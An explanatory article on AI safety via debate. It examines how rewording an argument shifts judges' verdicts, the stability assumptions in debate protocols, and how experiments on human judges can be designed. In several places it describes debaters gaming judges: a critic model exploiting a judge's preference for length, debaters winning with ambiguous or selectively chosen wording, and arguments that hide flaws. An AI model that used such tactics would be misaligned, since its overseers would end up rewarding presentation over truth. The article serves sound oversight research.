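# Measuring how much judges' verdicts move when arguments are reworded

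## Debate, judges and the problem of wording

AI safety debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which one won. Developers use that decision as a training signal, adjusting the systems to argue more often in the ways that win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

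Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which aims to reward the right behaviour in an AI system when people cannot efficiently check that behaviour themselves. Much current training depends on people comparing outputs and stating which they prefer, and this works as long as they can tell a good output from a bad one. A rater who cannot tell whether a long program will run can give little useful feedback on it. Debate is meant to help by adding a second system with an incentive to point out the broken line.

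Debate is a zero-sum game in which two systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making brief statements, up to a limit, and the judge then names a winner. Irving and colleagues use the example of a person asking where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of passports, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever hurts the other's case. Debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true in any given setting as a question for experiment.

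"AI Safety via Debate" compares debate with the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can count the score once the game is over. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because a judge's verdict can depend on the words the debaters chose, while the score of a finished Go game is the same however anyone describes it. If the judge would have decided the other way on the same argument in slightly different words, the winner may have won because of phrasing, and training will reinforce that phrasing.

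### From verdict to training signal

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a judge's verdicts as reward. They trained one language model both to write solutions to mathematics problems and to attack those solutions. A weaker language model, which they left unchanged, acted as judge. They sampled its decision eight times per debate and averaged the votes, so if six of the eight favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A turn of phrase that wins one more vote in eight therefore adds 0.125 to the solver's or critic's reward, and thousands of training steps push the model toward using it.

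The results mostly favoured debate. Without a critic, the judge's decisions matched the correct answers less and less as training went on, but adding a critic kept them accurate for much longer. In preliminary runs with no word limit, however, the critic's texts grew longer and it won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured longer texts. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance. Like wording, length is a feature of presentation that need not bear on who is right, and the critic learned to exploit it without being asked to. This failure is usually called judge hacking.

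That judge was a machine, but the most encouraging evidence that debate can help human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after reading a debate. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no gain. Participants still chose the wrong answer more than four times in ten after reading a debate, so factors other than the truth could still decide many verdicts.

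Whether debate helps depends on the judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe debate as an amplifier that should give better answers when the judge corrects a bias once it is revealed, and worse answers when the judge enjoys having the bias confirmed. They suspect that debate works above some threshold of ability and fails below it, though this is only an intuition. They also expect different ways of asking a question to interact differently with human biases. Sensitivity to wording is a weakness that an experimenter can test by varying the words and watching the answers.

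### The caffeine study

An example from the theory of debate shows where wording becomes a factor. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a hypothetical researcher who wants to pool the existing studies on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher's written plan is to search the literature, discard any study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. One AI debater carries out the plan and another watches for mistakes.

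Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement, so the debater has to predict what people would say. Suppose it wants to leave out a particular study and estimates a 75% probability that a human rater would find a clear flaw. If its opponent objects, actual raters judge it. The debater wins the point if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise the opponent wins. That share can change when the text the raters read changes, which could change who wins.

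Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the flaw itself unspecified. Here is an invented one, in three versions (a version being one exact wording of an argument):

- Version 1: "A third of the caffeine group stopped taking the pills before the exam, and the analysis excludes their scores."
- Version 2: "Before the exam, one in three students in the caffeine group quit the pills, and the analysis leaves out their scores."
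- Version 3: "A third of the caffeine group stopped taking the pills before the exam, and the analysis includes their scores."

Version 1 describes a real problem. The students who quit may be the ones caffeine kept awake at night, and without their scores the caffeine group looks better than it should. Version 2 rearranges the sentence and replaces several words but gives a rater the same reason to see a flaw. It is a meaning-preserving edit, a change of wording that should leave the correct verdict unchanged. Version 3 replaces only one of nineteen words, but the objection no longer holds because the group that the researchers drew at random stays intact. It is a meaning-changing edit, a change of wording, however short, that alters the correct verdict.

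The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to whether a verdict should change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to laws and contracts in which a misplaced comma cost companies and governments millions. A rater who gave the same answer to versions 1 and 3 would be reading carelessly, and an experiment that mixed edits that change the correct verdict with edits that don't would count careful reading as a defect. Some edits are hard to classify. If "many of the caffeine group" replaces "a third of the caffeine group", the claim becomes vaguer, and two careful readers could disagree about whether the correct verdict stays the same.

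### Counting changed verdicts

A verdict is a judge's answer to one question, here "yes, the study has a clear flaw" or "no". The verdict probability of a version of an argument is the share of judges who answer "yes" when given that exact wording. If researchers give the same text to one judge many times, it is the share of that judge's answers that are "yes". The verdict shift is the difference in verdict probability between two versions of the same argument. The flip rate is the share of judges whose answer changes between the two versions, in either direction.

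Verdict shift and flip rate can come apart completely. Take ten raters who each answer both version 1 and version 2, with numbers made up for illustration:

| | "Yes" to version 2 | "No" to version 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to version 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| "No" to version 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Six of the ten see a flaw in either case, so the verdict probability is 0.6 for both versions and the verdict shift is zero. Yet four raters changed their answer, two in each direction, and the flip rate is 0.4. In general, if *b* raters out of *n* go from "yes" to "no" and *c* go from "no" to "yes", then

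verdict shift = (*c* − *b*) / *n*, and flip rate = (*b* + *c*) / *n*.

The size of the shift cannot exceed the flip rate, and equals it only when all the changes are in the same direction. If all four raters had changed from "yes" to "no", the shift would have been −0.4 and the flip rate would still have been 0.4.

Which measure matters depends on what the verdicts are for. The caffeine protocol uses only the share of raters who see a flaw, so by that measure the rewording did no harm in this pool of ten. But a debater that knows its raters could show version 1 to the two who see a flaw only with that wording, version 2 to the two who see one only with the other, and either version to the rest. Eight of the ten would then see a flaw, up from six. This opportunity can be detected from the flip rate but not from the shift in the overall share, which is zero. However, people also change their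 answers for reasons unrelated to the text, so a raw flip rate means little without a repeat baseline, the rate at which the same raters flip when they read the identical version twice.

### The call for experiments on people

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government, launched a fund called the Alignment Project with international partners in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, total funding had reached £27 million by the time the fund announced its first 60 grants, in fields from mathematics to cognitive science. One of the fund's research agendas, UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, lists a single new question on which the institute knew of no prior work. The agenda calls for experiments with human subjects on how small perturbations affect scalable oversight protocols in practice.

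The institute's reason is that oversight protocols depend on stability, meaning that "small changes in inputs shouldn't produce drastically different outputs", and it may be impossible to prove mathematically that a given protocol is stable. The theory of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for instance, assumes a stability condition. If nobody can prove that the condition holds when real people supply the answers, it has to be tested empirically.

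As version 3 shows, the gloss needs a qualification, because some small changes in inputs should produce different outputs. The call also covers more than wording, since a perturbation could be a change in the instructions to raters or in the order of the speeches. Rewording deserves particular attention because the debaters write the text, and training rewards them for whatever text wins.

Earlier work came close to measuring the effect of rewording. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested asking judges for their opinion after successive statements to see whether it settles or keeps changing. That would track how people respond to new arguments, whereas a rewording test holds the argument fixed. UK AISI cites human studies at OpenAI in which malicious debaters could win by using ambiguous language, but that finding does not show how far a verdict moves when one phrase replaces another.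 Psychologists have decades of results on how irrelevant context distorts people's choices, but Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues complain in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that researchers have rarely applied that literature to judgements of open-ended text.

The closest human evidence since the call comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 369 people each judged one AI debate about a detective story. Manipulative styles of argument moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is good evidence that presentation matters to human judges of debate, but the study did not test small changes in wording. The researchers regenerated whole speeches, and for one of the four styles, verbosity, they also gave the speaker an extra supporting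 reason, so the results can't be used to work out the effect of changing a single phrase.

An experiment that answered the call directly would need several versions of an argument, a rule for which judges see which version, and a threshold to compare the result with. The experimenters would also need to check that the versions mean the same thing without relying on the verdicts under study. If they kept only the rewordings that did not change the verdicts, and counted those as meaning-preserving, they would find perfect stability by construction.

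What the experimenters can measure depends on whether each rater reads one version or both. If each rater reads only one, the experimenters learn the totals in the table above but not its inner cells, so they can estimate the verdict shift but cannot count flips. Having each rater read both versions lets them count flips, but remembering the first answer may influence the second.

Whether a verdict shift of 0.05 is large depends on the threshold it has to stay below. Suppose the debater in the caffeine example has claimed that 0.75 of raters see the flaw, and a meaning-preserving edit lowers the true share from 0.75 to 0.70. The debater still wins the point if the protocol lets the raters' share differ from the claim by up to 0.10, but loses it to the opponent if the protocol allows only 0.02.

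## What debate theory assumes about stability

In the caffeine protocol, small changes in the raters' answers must not change the conclusion of the researcher's plan by much. This condition determines how large a gap is allowed between a debater's claim and those answers. Theorists have since proposed related conditions for other protocols. The four below differ in what they count as a small change, and none includes a measure of how far apart two wordings are.

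Debate theory represents people as an oracle, a black box that takes a question as a string of symbols and returns only an answer. A protocol's tolerance is the largest change in those answers under which the protocol's guarantee still holds.

### Plans whose conclusion moves slowly

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their protocol doubly-efficient because honest debaters do little more work than the plan itself requires, while the verifier, who settles disputes by asking people, does far less. They treat the plan as a machine M that works through T small steps and sometimes puts a question to an oracle O. Raters disagree, so O answers a question z with "yes" only some of the time, and P(O(z) = yes) is the verdict probability of that exact wording. M is *K*-Lipschitz at O if, for any other oracle O′,

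largest change in P(M outputs yes) over all inputs < *K* × largest value of |P(O(z) = yes) − P(O′(z) = yes)| over all questions z.

If two pools of raters differ by at most 0.01 on every question, the probability that a plan with *K* = 5 reaches "yes" differs by less than 0.05 between the pools.

Every plan satisfies the condition for some *K*, because *K* never has to exceed a fixed multiple of the number of steps. The condition is only useful when *K* is small. For example, a hypothetical plan might accept a report only if raters approve all 1,000 of its passages. If raters are certain to approve each passage, the plan always accepts. If the probability of approval drops to 0.999 per passage, the plan accepts with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 0.368. A change of 0.001 in each approval probability therefore changes the acceptance probability by about 0.632, so *K* is at least 632.

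The debate is about a claim that the plan outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3. One debater defends the claim and an opponent disputes it. They first set *d* to 150*K*, rounded up, and then go through the plan's record one binary symbol at a time:

1. The debater states a probability p̂ that the next symbol is 1, given the earlier symbols on which it depends.
2. Independent copies of the debater and the opponent each supply a random number between 0 and 1. Adding the two and dropping any whole part gives a number that neither side can steer. The next symbol is 1 if this number is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
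3. The opponent may stop the debate here and challenge p̂.
4. After a challenge to an answer from people, the verifier puts that question to raters 192*d*² log 100 times. The debater loses if |p̂ from raters − p̂ claimed| ≥ 1/(4*d*), and wins otherwise.
5. If the opponent never challenges, the last symbol of the record decides the debate.

For *K* = 1, the allowance in step 4 is 1/600. A debater who claims that 75% of raters will see a flaw survives a challenge only if the measured share is between about 74.8% and 75.2%, and measuring it takes about 19.9 million answers. These numbers come from a worst-case proof and are impractical for running the protocol. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a version of that proof for the proof checker Lean, has different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust over their own.

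The constants matter less than how fast the number of questions to people grows. That number rises with *K*² and does not depend on the length of the plan, so the protocol saves human effort only while *K* stays well below the square root of T. For the plan with 1,000 passages, *K*² is about 400,000, and people could have read the passages instead.

The check works because of the Lipschitz condition. If every probability the debater states is within 1/*d* of the truth, the record matches what the plan would have produced with a slightly different oracle, and the conclusion moves by less than *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150. After allowing for sampling error, an honest debater with a true claim wins at least 3/5 of the time, and a false claim wins at most 2/5 of the time against an honest opponent. Repeating the debate widens that gap. Without the condition, a dishonest debater could shift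 every probability by an amount too small to fail a check, and over T steps these shifts could add up to a false conclusion.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) calculated the effect of such shading when the condition holds in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Their debater shifts every report in the same direction by less than 1/(16*d*). Against an honest opponent, its chance of winning stays within about 0.014 of the plan's true probability of "yes".

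### Arguments that survive scattered errors

Doubly-efficient debate requires someone to be able to write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge. Recursive debate avoids this requirement. A debater splits a claim into subclaims, and the opponent picks one to dispute, which the debater splits in turn. This repeats until one small question is left, and people judge only that question.

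A debater can hide a flaw in an argument where neither side can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a debater who claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows both sides that a factor exists, but neither can compute where it is, so the opponent cannot tell which interval to challenge.

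In their remedy, one system, the prover, splits the claim into *q* subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover picks a subclaim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim for *d* levels, until people answer the final question. The prover earns a reward when it correctly predicts the direction of an error. In the primes example, the estimator can spread its doubt evenly over the intervals, and a prover that does not know where the factor is cannot show that any single estimate is far off.

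This works for correct arguments only if they are stable. Let *z* be the right answers to the *q* subclaims and *f* the rule that combines them into an answer to the main claim. Now corrupt the answers at random, in any way that leaves each one wrong with probability at most ε, and call the result *z*′. The rule is ρ-stable at *z* if, for every ε > 0 and every corruption of this kind,

P(*f*(*z*′) ≠ *f*(*z*)) ≤ ρ × ε.

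The limit of ε applies to the marginal probability that each answer is wrong, which is its chance of being wrong taken by itself. An earlier version of the paper used conditional probabilities, the chance that one answer is wrong given the others, and the July 2026 version corrected this. A limit on marginal probabilities still allows errors to cluster.

The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. Suppose 60 of 90 studies are favourable. The claim fails once 15 of the 60 are wrong, since 45 out of 90 is not a majority. The most damaging corruption picks 15 of the 60 at random and makes them all wrong at once. Each favourable study is then wrong with probability 1/4, and the conclusion is wrong with probability 1, four times the probability for each study, so ρ = 4. If this corruption happens only one time in five, each study is wrong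 with probability 0.05 and the conclusion with probability 0.2, again four times as high.

In a debate with *d* levels, an honest prover with a ρ-stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 for ρ = 4, but for ρ = 50 it is 1/6,250,000, which is too weak a signal to train on.

An estimator can exploit an unstable argument by giving a badly wrong probability for the main claim, then nearly correct probabilities for the subclaims, each off by only about 1/*q*. Because the argument is unstable, those small errors are enough to account for the large one, so the estimates look consistent. An honest prover can then point only to the small errors in the subclaims.

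A prover gains nothing by making a wrong argument unstable. Whatever the prover does, and whether or not its argument is stable, some estimator with moderately more computing power can hold the prover's average payoff to 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error term. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a requirement for usefulness rather than safety. A prover can make an argument stable by taking a vote over many pieces of evidence, but this is safe only if the pieces are independent, which the protocol does not check.

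*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reason to doubt that a better protocol could do without stability altogether. The number ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity of the combining rule, which computer scientists already used to study how much of an input an algorithm must read. In the paper's protocol, the prover states an answer to every subclaim, and the opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit, the prover loses at once. A majority of 50 papers out of 99 has ρ = 50, because one bad paper among the 50 would overturn it, and a claim that needs all of its *n* parts to be true has ρ = *n*.

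If the sensitivity is within the limit, the opponent draws a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. When the main claim is false, the opponent draws a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. Over *d* levels, the opponent catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64, whereas a three-level tree with 99 subclaims at every split has 970,299 final questions.

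Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Any protocol that can only ask people questions, without examining how they reach their answers, needs on the order of ρ^*d* questions to tell a true claim from a false one. The bound concerns arguments that split claims in this recursive way, but for those arguments, no change to the rules of debate will make it possible to check a fragile argument with few questions.

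### Computations that a verifier can spot-check

Debate assumes two systems of similar ability, at least one of which has a reason to be truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that this is realistic and use a single prover instead. Because there is no opponent to point out mistakes, most of their protocols need their own stability condition.

A computation that uses people's answers to ℓ questions is ε-robust if, for every input, changing at most ε × ℓ of the answers leaves its output the same. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so changing one answer can change which questions follow. The definition counts only the answers that someone altered, not later answers that differ because the questions changed.

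Their simplest protocol uses cryptography. The prover sends a short digital fingerprint of a complete list of questions and answers, which prevents it from changing the list later. It then proves that the computation, run with those answers, produces the claimed output. The verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and checks them against people's answers. If more than a fraction ε of the entries are wrong, checking a small multiple of 1/ε entries will probably find an error. With ε = 0.05, for example, 60 checks find one more than 95% of the time, however long the list is. If a smaller fraction is wrong, the errors cannot have changed the output.

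Without robustness the method fails, because errors too rare for the sample to catch could change the output. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover method covers all computations that consult an oracle. If the oracle's answers follow no pattern and the output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues have one protocol that needs no robustness, but it works only for an oracle that a low-degree polynomial can represent. Their example is a database rather than human judgement.

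The 90 studies show how ε-robustness relates to ρ. The majority survives any fourteen errors, but fifteen can break it. If there are fifteen errors, a verifier who picks one of the 90 studies at random finds an error with probability 1/6. An opponent who knows that the errors must be among the 60 favourable studies picks only from those, and finds one with probability 1/4. Li and colleagues state more generally that ε-robustness guarantees a ρ of order 1/ε, and that choosing where to sample can lower ρ.

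Chen and colleagues think robustness is natural for human judgement, because an output that depends on a few error-prone answers means little. Where robustness is missing, they suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing the question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. Rephrasing helps only if most versions lead people to the right answer. If every version leaves out the same awkward fact, the majority will repeat the mistake.

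### People who are sometimes wrong

Asking more raters removes random disagreement but not mistakes they share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their results extend to an oracle that answers some questions incorrectly. Geoffrey Irving took up this problem for UK AISI in a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

The three conditions so far are limits on the computation. Irving starts with a limit on people. Let μ be a distribution over questions. The assumption is that

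P(people are wrong about *x*, when *x* is drawn from μ) ≤ ε,

and that nobody knows where the errors are.

Irving adds a rule called "Bob rejection", which lets the second debater, usually called Bob, choose a classifier that rejects some questions. The classifier may reject at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from the distribution μ. Whenever the debate reaches a rejected question, Bob may replace the human answer with any answer he likes. This lets Bob do at least as much damage as the real errors could, so an argument that still wins does not depend on any small set of answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the first debater can win exactly when such an argument exists. Irving is less sure what happens with realistic limits on computation.

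The opponent can't write down a classifier over all possible questions because it would be too large. Irving proposes freezing a copy of the opponent and asking the copy, starting fresh each time, whether to reject a given question. Sampling questions from the distribution μ shows whether the copy rejects too many. However, the copy has to work out a great deal in advance.

The guarantee no longer holds if people are wrong more often than ε, or if the debaters can steer towards questions that people get wrong. The second risk depends on which distribution μ describes, which also matters when comparing measured shifts with these tolerances.

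A commenter on the post raised a difficulty in the other direction. If people were replaced with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop, the answers that bear on one particular program would be a tiny share of all answers. The opponent could therefore reject every one of them and defeat a true claim. The same could happen with wording. All the versions of a question about one caffeine study are a vanishingly small share of the questions people might face, so an opponent might be able to reject them all.

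Another comment asked how anyone could measure ε when the right answers are unknown. One reply was to pay for better answers, for instance from larger teams with more expertise and time, and compare ordinary answers with those. Another was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it a little, which sets the tolerance without measuring how often people are wrong.

### Two wordings are two questions

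All of these conditions compare answers to the same question. In the Lipschitz condition, for example, O(z) and O′(z) are two answers to one string of symbols, z. Versions 1 and 2 of the caffeine objection are different strings, so the condition doesn't compare O(version 1) with O(version 2). Formally, they are unrelated questions, and so are versions 1 and 3, even though those differ by only one word.

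A small *K* therefore does not show how raters respond to rewording. A plan that asks one rater one question and repeats the answer has a *K* of about 1, which is ideal, even if raters say "yes" to one version of the question 90% of the time and to a harmless paraphrase 10% of the time. Conversely, the plan with 1,000 passages would still have a large *K* even if raters ignored phrasing altogether.

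Wording still matters because the debaters write much of what raters read. In the caffeine example, the debater has to supply text from each study to show that it is following the plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75% of raters see a clear flaw when they read version 1 and 60% when they read version 2. A debater who wants to keep the study writes version 2 and reports 0.60. If the opponent objects, the verifier asks raters about version 2, finds a share close to 0.60, and the debater wins the point. The study is now less likely to be excluded than with version 1, even though the report was accurate. The tight allowance of 1/(4*d*) does not prevent this because it applies to the claim and the answers for one wording.

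The theory's requirement about wording is separate from its stability conditions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their protocol to cases in which the debater writes the argument as well as defending it. If the claim is true, the plan must accept some argument for it with probability above 2/3. If the claim is false, the plan must accept *every* argument, up to a length limit, with probability below 1/3. "Every argument" includes every rewording, so the assumption fails if raters mistakenly approve a single phrasing of a false argument often enough to exceed the 1/3 limit. The debate will then correctly confirm that the plan accepts that phrasing, even though the claim is false.

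The recursive protocols place the same burden on an earlier step. Li and colleagues define the right answer to a final question as whatever the oracle returns, so the oracle's answer counts as right even when the question is misleading. Before that point, people must be able to confirm that the subclaims, if answered correctly, would settle the main claim. Only this check can catch a loaded subclaim.

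A debater can influence a judge's other beliefs even when the verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues describe a debater who has to establish that a bridge is unsafe and who selects and frames true evidence so that it also suggests neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a belief about maintenance that nobody argued against. They propose letting the opponent challenge a small bias that persists over many steps, as well as a large error at one step. But that challenge compares the debater's stated probabilities with the oracle's answers to the questions as the debater worded them, so it would not catch a debater who reports probabilities honestly but chooses favourable wording.

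An experiment on rewording can still say something about these protocols. Imagine that raters see a reworded version *w*(z) in place of each question z that the plan asks, and that the plan uses their answers as before. This amounts to replacing O with another oracle, O′(z) = O(*w*(z)). The Lipschitz condition then gives

change in P(M outputs yes) < *K* × largest verdict shift between z and *w*(z), over all questions z.

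For example, if *K* = 5 and no verdict shifts by more than 0.02, the rewording moves the plan's conclusion by less than 0.1. When the edits preserve meaning, this limits how much phrasing alone can change the conclusion.

The other conditions are harder to connect to a verdict shift. The definitions of ρ-stability and ε-robustness treat the oracle's answer as a fixed yes or no rather than a share of raters. If that answer is the majority verdict, an edit that lowers the share of "yes" from 0.75 to 0.55 leaves it unchanged, while one that lowers the share from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses it. The relevant measure is then the number of questions on which an edit reverses the majority verdict.

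The Lipschitz bound also depends on the largest verdict shift across all questions that might come up under the plan. Experimenters can test only a sample of questions and edits, and training rewards a debater for finding the ones the experimenters missed.

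## Experiments that show each judge one version

The most direct way to measure a verdict shift is to give two wordings to two separate groups of people. This is a between-subject design, in which each judge sees only one version of a given argument. For versions 1 and 2 of the caffeine objection, which describe the same flaw in different words, the experiment has four steps:

1. The experimenters recruit judges from one pool and fix the question, here "Does this study have a clear flaw?"
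2. A random number sends each judge to version 1 or version 2. Everything else on the screen is the same.
3. Each judge answers yes or no, once.
4. The experimenters work out the share of "yes" in each group and subtract one from the other.

Suppose 780 of 1,560 judges say "yes" to version 1, and 858 of another 1,560 say "yes" to version 2. The verdict probabilities are 0.50 and 0.55, so the estimated verdict shift is 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.015 to 0.085.

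The difference between the two groups' verdicts measures the effect of the wording only because judges are assigned at random. Strict judges, hurried judges and judges who know some statistics are equally likely to land in either group, so a difference too large for chance must come from the wording. Excluding people after they are assigned can undo this. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people for their debate experiments and kept 507 responses, partly by dropping people who failed an attention check that came after the debate. The same rule could bias the comparison in a rewording experiment. If one version were harder to read and more of its readers failed the check, the experimenters would be comparing nearly all the readers of the easier version with only the most patient readers of the harder one. Screening people before assigning them is safer.

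### What the totals hide

Because no judge answers both versions, this design can't measure the flip rate. If the probability of a "yes" verdict is 0.50 for one version and 0.55 for the other, the flip rate could be 0.05, with five judges in 100 changing from "no" to "yes" and the rest keeping their verdicts. It could also be 0.95, with 45 changing from "yes" to "no" and 50 changing from "no" to "yes".

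Individual changes of answer nearly cancelled out in a part of Carro and colleagues' study where a single AI adviser argued for one answer. This part did not test wording, but the researchers asked each of 80 people for an answer before and after the session, so the individual changes are visible. Before the session 41 people were right, and afterwards 39 were, but 34 had changed their answer, 18 from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. This is not surprising, because the researchers had assigned the adviser the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others. Had they questioned one group beforehand and a different group afterwards, they would have concluded that the adviser made almost no difference.

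### How many judges it takes

The number of judges needed for each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two verdict probabilities. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level: if the wording makes no difference, one experiment in twenty will report a shift anyway. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that four experiments in five will detect a shift of the stated size if it exists. For a move from 50% to 55%,

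*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560.

The same formula gives these numbers for other shifts:

| Share of "yes", version 1 to version 2 | Verdict shift | Judges per version | Judges in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 0.20 | 90 | 180 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.10 | 385 | 770 |
| 50% to 55% | 0.05 | 1,560 | 3,120 |
| 50% to 52% | 0.02 | 9,800 | 19,600 |
| 50% to 51% | 0.01 | 39,200 | 78,400 |

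Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many judges, because the formula divides by the square of the shift. A study needs fewer judges when most people agree on the verdict, because answers then vary less from person to person. For example, detecting a move from 90% to 95% answering "yes" takes only about 430 judges per version.

A judge can take part more than once under the one-version rule if every verdict concerns a different argument. If 390 people each judged eight unrelated arguments, they would supply 3,120 answers. The experimenters could show each person version 1 of four arguments and version 2 of the other four, so that a lenient judge would raise both versions' totals equally. But this reduces the number of people needed only if the average shift over all eight arguments is enough, and a rise on one argument can cancel a fall on another in that average. The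 bound in the Lipschitz condition depends on the largest shift. To measure the shift on each of twenty arguments with the precision above, the experimenters would need 62,400 answers.

Reading one argument may also affect how a person reads the next, so Carro and colleagues gave each person a single debate.

### Reading one version in isolation

Showing each judge several versions usually takes fewer people, because comparing people with themselves removes the differences between people from the error (Greenwald, 1976, *Within-Subjects Designs*). Greenwald also lists the usual objections to this design: practice, sensitisation to what the experiment is about, and carry-over from one treatment to the next.

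A judge who has seen only version 2 has no earlier answer to remember or stay consistent with. The judge also can't compare the two sentences, notice that they report the same dropouts, and work out that the experiment is about phrasing. The same is true in a debate, where the debater picks one wording and the judge never sees the alternatives. The between-subject shift is therefore a fair estimate of what a debater would gain by picking the other wording.

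But Greenwald points out that a between-subject design has context effects too, since receiving only one treatment is itself a context. In the best-known demonstration, from 1999, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked people to rate how large a number was on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). One group rated the number 9 and another rated 221, and on average the first group gave the higher rating. Birnbaum's explanation was that people compared each number with others of the same length, so 9 seemed large among single-digit numbers and 221 seemed small among three-digit ones.

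For that pair, the explanation turned out to be wrong. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, reproduced the result with Birnbaum's scale, where 9 received an average rating of 6.10 and 221 an average of 4.51. The order reversed when they used a slider that showed no numbers, with averages of 2.61 for 9 and 3.79 for 221. It also reversed on a scale from 1 to 1,000. More than half the people who rated 9 on the original scale gave it a 9, which suggests that they confused the response scale with the range of numbers they were supposed to compare 9 with. People rating 221 could not make the same mistake because the scale stopped at 10.

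Leong and colleagues then found pairs of numbers that do fit Birnbaum's general idea. Separate groups gave 9 an average rating of 2.43 and 009 an average of 1.94 on the slider, which the researchers scored from 1 to 10. The leading zeros apparently make people think of three-digit numbers. Other groups rated −2 as larger than 2, with averages of 2.37 and 1.58, probably because the minus sign makes people include negative numbers in the comparison.

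Writing 9 as 009 lowered the average rating by about half a point, even though the edit preserves the meaning. Deleting a minus sign changes the meaning with a single character, and it moved the ratings in the wrong direction. Judging by the second comparison alone, the experimenters would have concluded that people cannot tell positive numbers from negative ones.

Rating scales are especially open to this problem because each rater has to decide what the ends of the scale stand for. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't require that decision, and the rater can't copy a number from the argument into the answer. It may still require a standard, because whether a flaw is "clear" depends on what other flaws the rater has in mind, which the wording can influence. A choice between debater A and debater B should be the safest of the three, since the rater sees both sides of the comparison. Leong and colleagues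 tested only ratings, so this ordering is an inference from their explanation.

Some shifts of this kind are real effects of the wording rather than faults in the measurement. If a phrasing makes raters compare a flaw with worse flaws, and fewer of them then call it a clear flaw, the debater who chose that phrasing gains an advantage. A between-subject experiment would measure that advantage correctly. It would not show that any individual rater holds inconsistent beliefs, because a rater who saw both versions might well notice that they are equivalent.

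### Experiments with human debate judges

Researchers compared ways of arguing, rather than ways of wording an argument, in the two main recent studies of whether debate makes human judges more accurate.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. The judges assessed 121 factual claims about the disease as true or false. In the debate condition, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either copy. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for an assigned side, which was right half the time. After quality checks, 448 sessions of each kind remained, several per person.

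Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the session to 70.1% after it with debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Most of debate's advantage came from judges with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptical judges the gap was 4.7 points, which is not statistically significant. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of climate claims and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4–10% across the two subjects.

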